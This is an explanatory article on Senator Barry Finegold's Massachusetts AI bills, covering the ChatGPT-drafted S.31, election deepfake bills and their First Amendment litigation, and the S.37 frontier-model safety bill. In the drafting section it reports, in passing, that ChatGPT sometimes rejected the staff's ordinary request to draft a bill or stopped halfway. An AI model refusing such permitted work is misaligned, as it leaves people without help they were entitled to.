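# Barry Finegold's AI bills in Massachusetts, from the ChatGPT-drafted bill of 2023 to frontier-model safety rules

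## The 2023 bill drafted with ChatGPT

Barry R. Finegold, a lawyer, is a Democratic state senator from Andover, Massachusetts, who has filed a series of bills to regulate artificial intelligence since January 2023. He won a seat in the Massachusetts House of Representatives in 1996 and served from January 1997 until January 2011, when he moved to the state Senate. In 2014 he ran for state treasurer instead of seeking another Senate term, and lost the Democratic primary to Deb Goldberg. He won his old Senate seat back in 2018 and has held it since January 2019. BallotReady's *Barry R. Finegold* lists his current term as ending on January 6, 2027. The Massachusetts Legislature lists him as chair of the Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity for 2021–2022. That committee later handled his first AI bill. In the 2025–2026 session he is Senate chair of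 the Joint Committee on Economic Development and Emerging Technologies.

That first bill deals with generative AI models, which are machine-learning models that produce text, images or other output. One such model is behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023) explains that the models behind chatbots work by repeatedly predicting the next word. These predictions depend on the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size. The 2023 bill does not use the term "frontier model", which means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Finegold's later safety bills concern frontier models, and each sets its own legal threshold for them.

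The Massachusetts Legislature sits in two-year sessions that begin in January of odd-numbered years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of a session dies. A new bill gets a docket number, then a bill number, and goes to a joint committee of senators and representatives, which holds a public hearing. The committee can recommend the bill as it stands, let it lapse, or write a new draft that replaces one or more of the bills before it. The replaced bills then "accompany" the new draft and do not advance separately. Many bills go next to the Ways and Means committee of one chamber, which reviews their cost, and a good number never leave it. If the Senate and House pass different versions, a conference committee of three senators and three representatives negotiates one text, which both chambers must accept before it goes to the governor.

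### The text of S.31

Finegold filed the bill on January 20, 2023, and it became Senate bill 31 (S.31). The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (2023) contains the full text, which is short. The bill would have added chapter 93A½ to the state's General Laws, directly after chapter 93A, the consumer protection statute.

The duties in the new chapter fall on any company "operating" a large-scale generative model, defined as one with at least one billion parameters, regardless of the company's revenue, number of users or place of business. A small law firm that ran a downloaded model of that size on its own server would have had the same obligations as OpenAI. In early 2023 the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, but also the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion that hobbyists ran on their own computers. The image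 generator Stable Diffusion was very close to the threshold, with 860 million parameters in its image network and another 123 million in the part that processes the user's prompt. The same threshold would now cover nearly every language model in commercial use. Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 model, built to run on phones, has 1.2 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion.

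The bill's definition of "parameter" also creates uncertainty, because it covers any variable or value that controls how a model operates or what it outputs. That includes settings an operator chooses, such as the maximum length of an answer, and arguably the user's prompt. A few dozen settings make no difference to a count in the billions, but the intermediate values a model computes while it runs could, since there are a great many of them and they determine the output. So a company whose model had 300 million trained parameters could not have been sure it was exempt.

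Section 3 of the new chapter sets six operating standards. The first prohibits using the model to discriminate against people on the basis of characteristics that state or federal law protects. A company that took every sensible precaution would still be in breach if a customer used its chatbot to reject job applicants by race. The third standard requires only "reasonable" security for the personal data in the training set, a term courts know well.

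The second standard, on plagiarism, says a company must either put a distinctive watermark in all the text its model generates or give users a way to check whether a given output came from the model. In an interview for Governing's *Massachusetts Lawmaker Uses ChatGPT to Draft Bill Limiting Its Use*, Finegold called the watermark "the most important thing" and suggested that New York City's public schools would not have banned ChatGPT if it had had one. Andrew Sellars, a law professor at Boston University, saw no technical way to do it, Li reported in *State Senator drafts legislation to regulate tools like ChatGPT*.

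That doubt was soon out of date. On January 24, 2023, four days after Finegold filed the bill, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a workable method. Before the model picks each word or word fragment, the software uses the preceding one to divide the vocabulary at random into favored and disfavored halves, then raises the odds of the favored words. Anyone who knows the rule can then count the favored words in a passage. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 should be favored, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a passage with 150 is about seven standard deviations above chance. Google DeepMind put a related scheme, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot, and reported in *Nature* in October 2024 that users noticed no loss of quality in a trial on some 20 million responses. In May 2025 Google announced a portal where people can check whether text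 or images came from its tools, which is close to the authentication process in Finegold's bill. The portal was at first open only to selected testers.

So a company that runs its own model on its own servers could meet the duty today, but it is unclear how much the duty would achieve. OpenAI said in August 2024 that it had also built a text watermark but had not released it, and that a user could defeat it by having another model reword the output. Watermarks are weak in short answers and computer code, which leave few choices of wording, and anyone who downloads a model with open weights can switch the watermark off. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, but not in text.

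The fourth standard, informed consent, is much harder to satisfy. A company must have it before collecting, using or disclosing individuals' data, and the bill does not define "data". Read literally, "individuals" includes everyone whose posts, photographs or biographical details appear in the web pages from which a model learned. No developer could find and ask them all, so the duty would come close to a ban on training with text gathered from the open web. Sellars thought federal law set no such barrier, and told Li that the Supreme Court seemed unlikely to treat web scraping as a breach of the federal anti-hacking statute. Governing's *Lawmakers Experiment With ChatGPT to Write Bills* describes the bill's rule more narrowly, as one about consent from users, which a sign-up screen could handle.

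The last two standards also have gaps. Companies must delete or de-identify personal data no longer needed for the model, which is simple for stored files but very difficult for passages that a model has memorized in its parameters. Companies must also carry out "regular" risk assessments, but the bill doesn't specify how often or in what format, and it doesn't require companies to share the results with anyone outside the company. The risk assessment requirement is the part of S.31 closest to the later frontier-model bills.

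Companies would also have to register with the attorney general within 90 days of the act's effective date. The act would take effect 90 days after passage, so existing companies would have about six months after passage to register. The bill sets no other deadline, so a company that launched its first model a year later would already have missed it, and no clause requires companies to update their entries. The registration would have to describe the model's capacity, training data, intended use, design process and methodologies, and how the company collects, stores and secures data. The attorney general would have to keep a public registry of the companies, but it is unclear whether the public would see the descriptions or only the names.

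The attorney general enforces these requirements by writing regulations and by suing under section 4 of chapter 93A. The regulations could have settled much of what the text leaves open. Section 4 allows a court to order a company to stop a violation and to impose civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. The bill gives individuals no right to sue. A closing section, which has no legal effect, assigns responsibility for any errors to the bill's human authors, not the language model.

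### How the office used ChatGPT

All that is known about the drafting comes from Finegold and his office, who described it to several reporters in the last days of January 2023. His office supplied the policy. Finegold told WBZ NewsRadio that his staff had to instruct the chatbot to include the attorney general's office, risk assessments and plagiarism. It took several prompts, and he told MassLive that they had to "nudge" the program toward a workable draft. Sometimes ChatGPT rejected the request to draft a bill or stopped halfway through an answer. Governing reported that it also repeated the staff's input and had trouble formatting a bill in the style of the General Laws.

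A spokesperson credited ChatGPT with defining a key term, expanding the operating standards and clarifying the registration process. S.31 defines only two terms, so ChatGPT's definition must be either the one that sets the billion-parameter threshold or the loose one of "parameter". These definitions and the registration process, which has a single deadline, are the weakest parts of the text. It would be unfair to blame ChatGPT for these faults, since staff edited the draft and Finegold signed it, but the parts the office praised needed more checking than they got.

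Finegold and his office both estimated that ChatGPT's draft was 70 percent of the way to being usable, an impression not based on a count of lines. Finegold compared the program to a self-driving car, which does well until it snows. His office told Axios for *Massachusetts could rein in ChatGPT* (2023) that ChatGPT added the closing disclaimer unprompted.

The spokesperson told Li that the bill was drafted with ChatGPT to "illustrate its power". Finegold gave MassLive a second reason, the need to regulate that power, and he repeatedly cited social media as the precedent. He thought government had failed to set rules for Facebook while the company was young, and he did not want to be late again. He told WBZ that he worried about people passing off machine-written text as their own work or as information from a trusted source, and about AI replacing people in their jobs. But he also said that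 chatbots could do "amazing things", and he thanked OpenAI for the assist when he announced the bill on Twitter, in a post reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Barry Finegold*.

Josh Cutler, a Democratic representative from Pembroke, also used ChatGPT that month to write a bill on AI in mental health care. LexisNexis' *ChatGPT Draws State Lawmakers' Attention to AI* (2023) gives its number as H.1974. Anyone using AI in mental health services would need advance approval from a professional licensing board, built-in safeguards and a plan for human monitoring. Patients would have to give informed consent and be free to opt out. Cutler wrote that a "very brief query" had produced the text. He later conceded to CommonWealth Beacon, in *Does artificial intelligence belong in therapy*, that the ChatGPT authorship was a "gee whiz shiny object", but he thought the substance mattered more.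 His bill is easier to apply than Finegold's because it deals with one use of AI in a field that already has licensing boards.

A few days after Finegold's filing, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution in Congress that ChatGPT had written in full from a short prompt. By March 2023, LexisNexis had counted AI measures in at least 28 states. Most would have set up task forces, commissions or agencies, while S.31 would have placed duties directly on companies. It also appeared to be the only measure in the country that named ChatGPT.

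Later that year, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written all of it. Councilman Ramiro Rosário had kept this secret because he expected his colleagues to refuse to vote on it. Finegold favored disclosure, telling the Associated Press that he supported using ChatGPT to write bills "as long as it's clear". He also said the tool could help find and cite existing laws correctly. That was optimistic for 2023, when chatbots often invented facts, and his own staff's trouble with the format of the General Laws does not support it.

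### Reactions

Sellars gave the sharpest criticism. He found the stunt "fun and provocative" but the bill "a bit vapid and a bit empty", which was also his opinion of ChatGPT's writing in general. He wanted the rules on discrimination and plagiarism to be more clearly defined, and the bill's text supports his criticism, at least on discrimination.

The business objection came from two lawyers, Ostberg and McAndrew (2024), in *A Brave New Year*. They called the aim of protecting creators and citizens commendable but thought that the disclosure rules might sink the bill. If competitors could read a company's training methods in a public registry, AI businesses might leave Massachusetts. They allowed that the structure of the registry was unclear, and their objection depends on that point, since a registry of names alone would reveal no secrets. Leaving the state might not have helped a company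 either, as the bill does not limit its duties to companies located there. (They also named Adam Gomez of Hampden County as the sponsor. Gomez had added his name to Finegold's petition on July 10, 2023.)

A student opinion piece of February 2023, *Let's be smart about regulating AI*, called the bill an "excellent framework" but too narrow. It correctly pointed out that S.31 would not cover most of the algorithms that already shape mortgage lending and policing, because they are not generative. The piece also credited the bill with giving the attorney general power over AI through "algorithmic auditing", but S.31 contains no audit provision.

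On the day of the committee hearing, Garrity and Kashinsky gave ChatGPT the bill and asked for arguments on both sides, as they reported in *ChatGPT enters legislative chat* (2023). Its arguments in favor were privacy, intellectual property and protection against bias. Its arguments against were bureaucratic burdens on innovation and the risk that the rules would soon be out of date. Finegold thought it had done "a pretty good job". The reporters saw no rush on Beacon Hill to regulate AI, and advocacy groups seemed to be focusing on data privacy. Finegold himself said the federal government was responsible for setting guardrails. He feared that without federal action, a patchwork of state laws, which would have included his own bill, might make chatbots "almost impossible to regulate".

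### From S.31 to S.2539

The Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity heard S.31 and other bills on July 13, 2023 (Akin, *Massachusetts Senate Bill 31*, 2023). On December 28 the committee merged it into a new draft, S.2539, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2023). The 45-page draft replaced thirteen bills, three of them Finegold's. Most of it concerned cybersecurity, including incident response, reporting by operators of critical infrastructure, and notices to people whose data had leaked. It would also have banned robots and drones that carry weapons. Wilmington Apple's *State Senator Barry R. Finegold* (2024), a February 2024 list of his legislation, includes S.31 among the bills that committees reported favorably. But the committee recommended the new draft, not S.31, and LegiScan's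 *Drafted with the help of ChatGPT to regulate generative artificial intelligence models* (2023) lists S.31 as dead from December 28.

Part of S.31 survived in a section of S.2539 that would create an Automated Decision Making Control Board. The board would have 21 members, with seats for legislators, the courts, the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, academics and business. It would survey how government and private organizations use software to make or assist decisions about people, and then write rules for that use. The rules would cover, among other subjects, the security of personal data used in training, informed consent, and the deletion or de-identification of data no longer needed. These three subjects repeat the third, fourth and fifth operating standards of S.31 in nearly the same words, but the new section improves on them by having the board define informed consent.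 The attorney general could again sue under section 4 of chapter 93A, and violations would carry fines of up to $1,000 a day.

S.31, however, regulated companies that operate large generative models, while the board's rules would bind state and local agencies and any other entity in Massachusetts that uses an automated decision system, generative or not. This addressed the student writer's complaint about narrowness. But the section had no parameter threshold, watermark requirement, register of AI companies or duty on developers to assess risks, so it would have had little effect on the makers of ChatGPT unless they used such a system in the state themselves.

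S.2539 went to Senate Ways and Means on the day it appeared and stayed there. The next entry in its history is "No further action taken", dated December 31, 2024. Two weeks later, Senator Michael Moore filed it again for the new session as S.49. The petition with the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Moore and Senator James Eldridge, but not Finegold. According to FastDemocracy's *An Act relative to cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025), the joint committee recommended S.49 on May 12, 2025, and sent it to Senate Ways and Means. The Massachusetts Legislature still listed it there on November 12, 2026. Van Voorhis reported that in January 2025 Finegold told a meeting of real estate executives that he was about to file "a much more comprehensive bill", along the lines of what California had done.

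## The deepfake bills

A deepfake is synthetic or altered audio, images or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Finegold filed a bill on deepfakes in election campaigns on January 4, 2024, almost a year after S.31, which included a watermark requirement. The new bill became S.2730, published by the Massachusetts Legislature as *An Act relative to deceptive and fraudulent deepfakes in election communications* (2024). Representative Frank Moran added his name in April. WHAV's *Finegold bill would ban deepfake depictions of candidates or political committees* (2024) linked the bill to a robocall, sent just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told voters there not to vote. The calls did not prompt the bill, since they went out more than two weeks after Finegold filed it, but they became the standard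 example in the debate.

### The text of S.2730

S.2730 would prohibit distributing a "deceptive or fraudulent deepfake" of a candidate or political party within 90 days of an election, unless the deepfake is labeled. The ban would apply to private individuals as well as to campaigns, companies and political committees. The candidate or party must be on the "state or local ballot", and it is unclear whether that includes candidates for president or Congress.

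To count as a deepfake, an image or recording must be realistic but false, and it must depict the candidate or party with the intent to injure their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". It must also lead a reasonable person either to take it for real or to get a fundamentally different impression than the unaltered original would give. The distributor must have known that it was a deepfake, or reasonably should have known. The candidate's consent is not part of the test, though a candidate who had approved a fake would have no reason to sue.

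The bill defines synthetic media by reference to "generative adversarial network techniques", a way of making images that newer methods had largely displaced by 2024, "or other digital technology". Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that laws tied to a technology age badly. A liar can evade a narrow definition by switching tools, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. The phrase "or other digital technology" makes Finegold's definition broad, so a campaign that doctored a photograph by hand would need a label stating that the image "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". Most viewers would take that to mean that AI had made the change.

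The label on an image or video must be at least as large as the largest other text, and on a video it must stay on screen throughout. Satire and parody need no label. News broadcasters are exempt if they tell the audience that the material's authenticity is in question. Newspapers and news websites are exempt if they state clearly that the material is false. A station that is paid to air a deepfake is exempt if it made a good-faith effort to check.

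Suppose a supporter of one candidate posts a three-minute recording two weeks before a state election, in which the opponent's cloned voice admits to taking a bribe. S.2730 allows the post if it has a spoken label at the beginning, at the end and at least once in between, although the opponent could still sue for defamation. Without the label, the opponent could ask a court to order the supporter to stop and claim damages of up to $10,000 per incident. The court could also make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. The bill sets no fine and gives no state official the power to enforce it. It also covers deepfakes of political parties, but gives parties no right to sue.

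People who passed the recording on could also be liable. The bill makes intent to injure or deceive part of the definition of a deepfake, but it does not clearly require each distributor to have that intent. So a neighbor who forwarded the recording in good faith, but should have recognized it as a fake, would be at risk of liability.

Two weeks is also very little time for a candidate to go to court. A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but the candidate must first find out who posted the recording, and the bill has no faster procedure for the last days of a campaign. Any damages would come long after the vote. S.2730 would probably have restrained campaigns and committees, which can be identified and made to pay damages, much more than anonymous posters.

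### Finegold's reasons and the 2024 hearing

In his *S.2730 Written Testimony* to the Joint Committee on Election Laws, Finegold defended the bill as a disclosure measure, comparing the label to the notice that tells voters who paid for a political advertisement. He repeated his view that lawmakers had "missed the boat" on social media, and counted fourteen states with comparable laws. He also cited the Biden robocall and a school principal whom someone had framed as a racist with fake audio. The bill would not have helped the principal, who was not a candidate.

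GBH News' *Beacon Hill weighing how to prevent campaign season AI deepfakes* (2024) describes a demonstration that his office also arranged. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit Civic AI Security Program used a YouTube clip to fake the voice of one of Finegold's aides. He also wrote a social media post in the style of a local news outlet, with a false report about parking charges at polling places. S.2730 would have covered the cloned voice if the aide had been a candidate. It would not have covered the parking post, which depicted no one but could have kept people from voting.

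CommonWealth Beacon's *Lawmakers hear testimony on bill banning political deepfakes* quotes two lobbyists from the May 2024 hearing, neither of whom opposed the idea. Chris Gilrein of TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, supported clear disclosure but wanted the duty to fall on the sponsor or creator of a message rather than the platform that carries it. Craig Holman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the committee that the bill already exempted social media platforms that made a reasonable effort to identify deepfakes. The bill's text has no such exemption. Its good-faith clause covers only radio and television stations. To be exempt, a social media company would have to argue that it was a website that "routinely carries news".

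Platforms have a stronger defense in Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for most of what users post. In August 2025, a judge relied on Section 230 to strike down AB 2655, a California law on platforms and election deepfakes, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

### The redraft and the House bills

GBH News reported that Finegold also wanted to add his language to the state budget. The Senate budget amendment in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Deepfake Election Media* came from four other senators: Michael Moore, Bruce Tarr, Patrick O'Connor and Mark Montigny. The House had added a labeling rule for AI in political advertisements to its budget in April. Neither proposal became law.

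Moore's wording lasted longer than Finegold's. On June 21, 2024, the Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity replaced S.2730 with a new draft, S.2831, which Moore signed for the committee. The new draft, *An Act relative to disinformation in elections* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2024), follows the budget amendment's central prohibition almost word for word but extends the window from 60 days to 90. It also requires proof that the distributor acted with "actual malice", which in American libel law means knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The candidate must prove the case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil suits. These changes would protect the neighbor who forwarded the recording in good faith.

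S.2831 is broader in other ways. It has no cap on damages, lets the attorney general ask for a court order, and also covers fakes about the safety or running of an election. It still permits a fake that carries a label, but the new label doesn't mention AI, so it also suits a photograph altered by hand. S.2831 died at the end of the session.

Moore filed the Senate's election-misinformation bill, S.44, at the start of the next session. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect against election misinformation* (2025) lists no other petitioner. The versions that advanced came from the House. Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier filed the bill behind H.5093, according to *House Passes AI/Election Legislation* (2026). The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act enhancing disclosure requirements for synthetic media in political advertising* (2025) records that House Minority Leader Bradley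 Jones presented H.846, which became H.5094. The House passed both bills on February 11, 2026, by votes of 154–3 and 157–0.

H.5093 takes most of its language from S.2831 but drops the label exemption, so the bribery recording would be illegal even with a warning on it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to protect against election misinformation* (2026), the text of H.5093, also prohibits deliberate falsehoods in any medium about when, where and how to vote, about election certification and about endorsements. That would cover the parking post if a court treated the charge as a false requirement for voting. In *House Passes Bills Regulating AI Use in Elections* (2026), House Speaker Ron Mariano described the two bills as banning AI in campaign ads for 90 days before an election. That overstates them, because H.5093 does not restrict honest uses of AI.

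The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act enhancing disclosure requirements for synthetic media in political advertising* (H.5094, 2026) would require labels on political advertisements with audio or video that generative AI substantially produced, even if they deceive no one. The maximum fine is $1,000. The bill applies to advertisements that campaigns, parties, political committees or people using contributions pay for, so the supporter who posted the bribery recording for free would not have to label it. Neither would a campaign that mailed out a faked photograph, because the bill covers only audio and video.

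### The free-speech dispute

The main objection to all these bills is that the First Amendment protects even false political speech, so a state may restrict it only if nothing milder would work. Judge John Mendez made this argument at length in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which struck down another California law, AB 2839. The law punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not flattering ones, which Mendez considered viewpoint discrimination. Defamation and fraud are traditional exceptions to the First Amendment, but they generally require actual harm, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely".

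The law therefore had to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that California had such an interest, citing the Biden robocall among other evidence that deepfakes can mislead voters. But he found that the state had not shown that fact-checking, public education and existing laws on defamation and privacy would fail. He suggested that a narrower law might cover only falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting, or allow lawsuits only by candidates who had suffered actual harm.

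S.2730 is milder than AB 2839, which let any recipient of a deepfake sue and required satirists to label their work. Supporters defend the bill by relying on this difference. "It's not a ban," Holman told the Massachusetts committee, calling the bill "transparency legislation". State Senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored a similar law in Montana, made the same defense in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*.

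That defense has since failed in two federal courts. Hawaii's law also allowed deepfakes with a label, under nearly the same rules on lettering and duration as Finegold's. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down in January 2026, in a ruling quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). She found that the state could instead answer fakes with accurate information and teach voters to recognize them. She also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess how much risk of harm it allowed. Hawaii's law was harsher than Finegold's in some respects. It carried criminal penalties and applied from February of each election year.

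The Montana case is even closer to Finegold's bill. Montana's law applies to AI content that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation of the candidate or party", and that phrase, as given in MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), matches S.2730 word for word. Dan Bartel, a former legislator, sent mailers with altered photographs of candidates. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him, says in *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) that the added pride flags and pronoun pins symbolized bills the candidates had supported. But a voter could also have thought the pictures were real, and Finegold's exemption for satire would leave a court to decide whether they were satire.

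On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled that the Montana law probably violates the First Amendment. Her order protects only Bartel and his committee while the case continues, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. None of these rulings binds a court in Massachusetts. Minnesota can still enforce its outright ban only because the legislator who challenged it waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

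Supporters have a better argument about timing. Public Citizen's *Tracker* warns that a deepfake could come out days or hours before an election, too late for anyone to debunk it. This is a weakness in the courts' preference for answering false speech with true speech. But it would justify a ban covering the last week or so more easily than one that lasts 90 days.

Labels may also have limited effect. The Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Warnings on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the posts, but labels that only identified an image as AI-made hardly changed people's willingness to share it.

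S.2730's weakest point in court would probably have been its "reasonably should have known" standard, since public officials who sue for libel must prove actual malice. S.2831 and H.5093 correct this. H.5093 is more vulnerable in another way because it is an outright ban. The think tank R Street objected to its predecessors, S.44 and H.76, for that reason in *Testimony in Opposition to MA S 44 and H 76*. However, H.5093's clause on when and where to vote is close to the narrow law that Mendez had in mind. H.5094 may be the safest of the four because it treats flattering and hostile advertisements alike, although it still forces speakers to carry a message from the state.

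### Massachusetts law at the end of 2026

Massachusetts went into the November 2026 election without a law on election deepfakes. Curi and Deehan (2026), in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*, found that both House bills were still in the Senate in late August, when 29 other states had such laws in effect. After July 31 of an election year the Legislature meets mostly in informal sessions, where a single objection can stop a bill, and the two-year session ends in January 2027. An advertisement by a Republican candidate for governor had already used a clone of Governor Maura Healey's voice. Lehman (2026), in *AI-generated campaign ads raise concerns about misleading voters ahead of elections*, reported that by late October several candidates for governor and the Legislature were using AI-made video, audio or photographs.

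The state does have a law on sexual deepfakes, a subject Finegold's bill did not address. House and Senate negotiators were working on it in May 2024, while S.2730 was in committee, and Healey signed it on June 20 as An Act to prevent abuse and exploitation. Representative Jeffrey Roy of Franklin had led the effort in the House. The law makes it a crime to distribute nude or sexual images of people without their consent in order to harm or harass them. It also covers computer-made images that a reasonable person would take for real. Offenders face up to two and a half years in jail and a fine of up to $10,000. The federal Take It Down Act also prohibits publishing such images, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them when the person depicted asks.

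## The 2025 frontier-model bill and its rewriting in committee

Finegold filed his "much more comprehensive bill" on January 17, 2025, two days after promising it to the real estate executives. He was the only petitioner. The bill became S.37, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). While S.31 applied to almost any company that ran a large generative model, S.37 applies mainly to the developers of a few very expensive ones and is meant to prevent mass deaths and enormous damage.

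### The text of S.37

A model counts as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold is roughly 300 times higher. A company that trains a covered model further on new data creates another covered model if this takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million.

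A model has to meet both conditions, and the second depends on the price of computing. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour this costs $139 million and the bill applies, but at $1.40 an hour it costs $97 million and the model is exempt. The state's secretary of technology services and security would have to update the thresholds for operations every year, but could not lower the dollar amounts, which would rise with inflation in the Boston area. A dangerous model that was cheap to train would therefore remain exempt. This was already a practical concern, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model cost less than $6 million.

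Before training a covered model, a developer must secure it against sophisticated attackers, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol must set out how the developer will test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. The developer must publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request. Critical harm includes mass casualties, a term the bill does not define, from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also includes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

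Finegold's summary, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety*, describes the shutdown requirement as a "killswitch" for the system and "any spinoffs". The bill's text is narrower and covers only copies the developer controls. A company that had published its model for download would have no duty to stop the copies on other people's computers, and no way to do so.

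The strongest clause prohibits releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the attorney general would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. Because the last factor depends on industry practice, the standard would be weak if every developer were careless.

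Each year the developer must hire an outside investigator to audit its compliance with the law. The bill calls this audit an investigation. A senior executive must also sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer has 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Companies that operate large computing clusters must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model, and must be able to cut them off. Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers can report dangers to the attorney general or another public body without retaliation, even if the model is below the threshold.

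The maximum penalty for a first violation is 5 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 15 percent for any later violation. If that cost was $200 million, the developer could owe up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second. These penalties apply only if the violation injured someone, damaged property, led to theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish its protocol would probably face a court order instead. A $10 million penalty is small compared with the $500 million in damage that can count as critical harm, but the attorney general could also seek damages.

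The "economic development" in the title refers mostly to an Artificial Intelligence Innovation Trust Fund. The secretary of economic development could use the fund for grants to AI companies, for research and for programs that help people start AI businesses. The bill puts no money into the fund. It also has the secretary of elder affairs certify the fund's revenue estimates, a provision that appears to be left over from another law.

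### The California original

S.37 is largely a copy of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Van Voorhis, who had not seen S.37, thought Finegold's mention of California might refer instead to laws that Newsom had signed, such as one that makes developers publish information about their training data.

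S.37 matches SB 1047 nearly word for word in its definitions of a covered model, critical harm, a safety incident and a computing cluster, and in the duties it sets before training and before release. Finegold's version halves California's penalties of 10 and 30 percent, which would have been $20 million and $60 million for the model in the example. It also changes the word "auditor" to "investigator". Under SB 1047, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds, while S.37 leaves them to the secretary, who may convene an advisory board. S.37 replaces California's plan for a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, with the trust fund and an annual report on the AI workforce.

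One small difference between the bills seems to be a mistake. Both extend some duties to "derivatives" of a covered model. In SB 1047, these include copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", such as access to new tools, and a separate clause covers fine-tuned copies. S.37 says "related to fine-tuning", which makes the separate clause largely pointless and could exempt a copy whose safeguards someone had removed by means other than fine-tuning.

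In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections apply equally to S.37, which has the same scope.

### Finegold's case and the September 2025 hearing

Finegold again defended regulation by comparing AI to social media, which he thought the state should have regulated 10 or 15 years earlier, when the platforms were starting to boom. The comparison is a fair argument for acting before the harm is obvious, but it doesn't show which rules to adopt. It also fits S.31 better than S.37, because S.37 exempts young companies until they can spend $100 million on a single model.

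Elizabeth Mahoney of the Massachusetts High Technology Council, a business group, told Van Voorhis that guardrails could help the industry, but she worried about "50 different sets of rules". Finegold responded at the committee's hearing on September 11, 2025, described in State House News Service's *Lawmakers Eying Regulation Seem Torn Over AI Risks, Rewards* (2025). He said Massachusetts was behind New York, California and Colorado, and should align its law with theirs so that it would be competitive rather than punitive. Michael Moore, the committee's Senate chair, did not expect the federal government to act "anytime soon".

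S.37 was one of 14 bills listed for that day's session, which lasted less than two and a half hours, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Hearing Details* (2025). Union leaders spoke mainly about employers' use of AI to monitor workers. Citizen Portal's *Experts and industry groups debate Massachusetts proposals for model audits, trust fund* (2025), an AI-written summary, mentions one engineer, Malik Patel, who described S.37's cybersecurity and audit requirements and wanted them to match federal guidance.

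Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, objected to thresholds based on spending. She cited New York's RAISE Act, which she thought applied to companies that put about $500 million into an algorithm. (The version that New York's legislature passed in June set the figure at $100 million in computing costs, the same as in S.37.) She argued that such a threshold discourages startups, because they hope to grow past it one day. That is possible, but a company that can pay for a $100 million training run can also pay for a safety protocol and an audit. The risk of being sued over a release would be a more serious deterrent. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said that she had "heard that line" before, when businesses opposed overtime and child safety laws.

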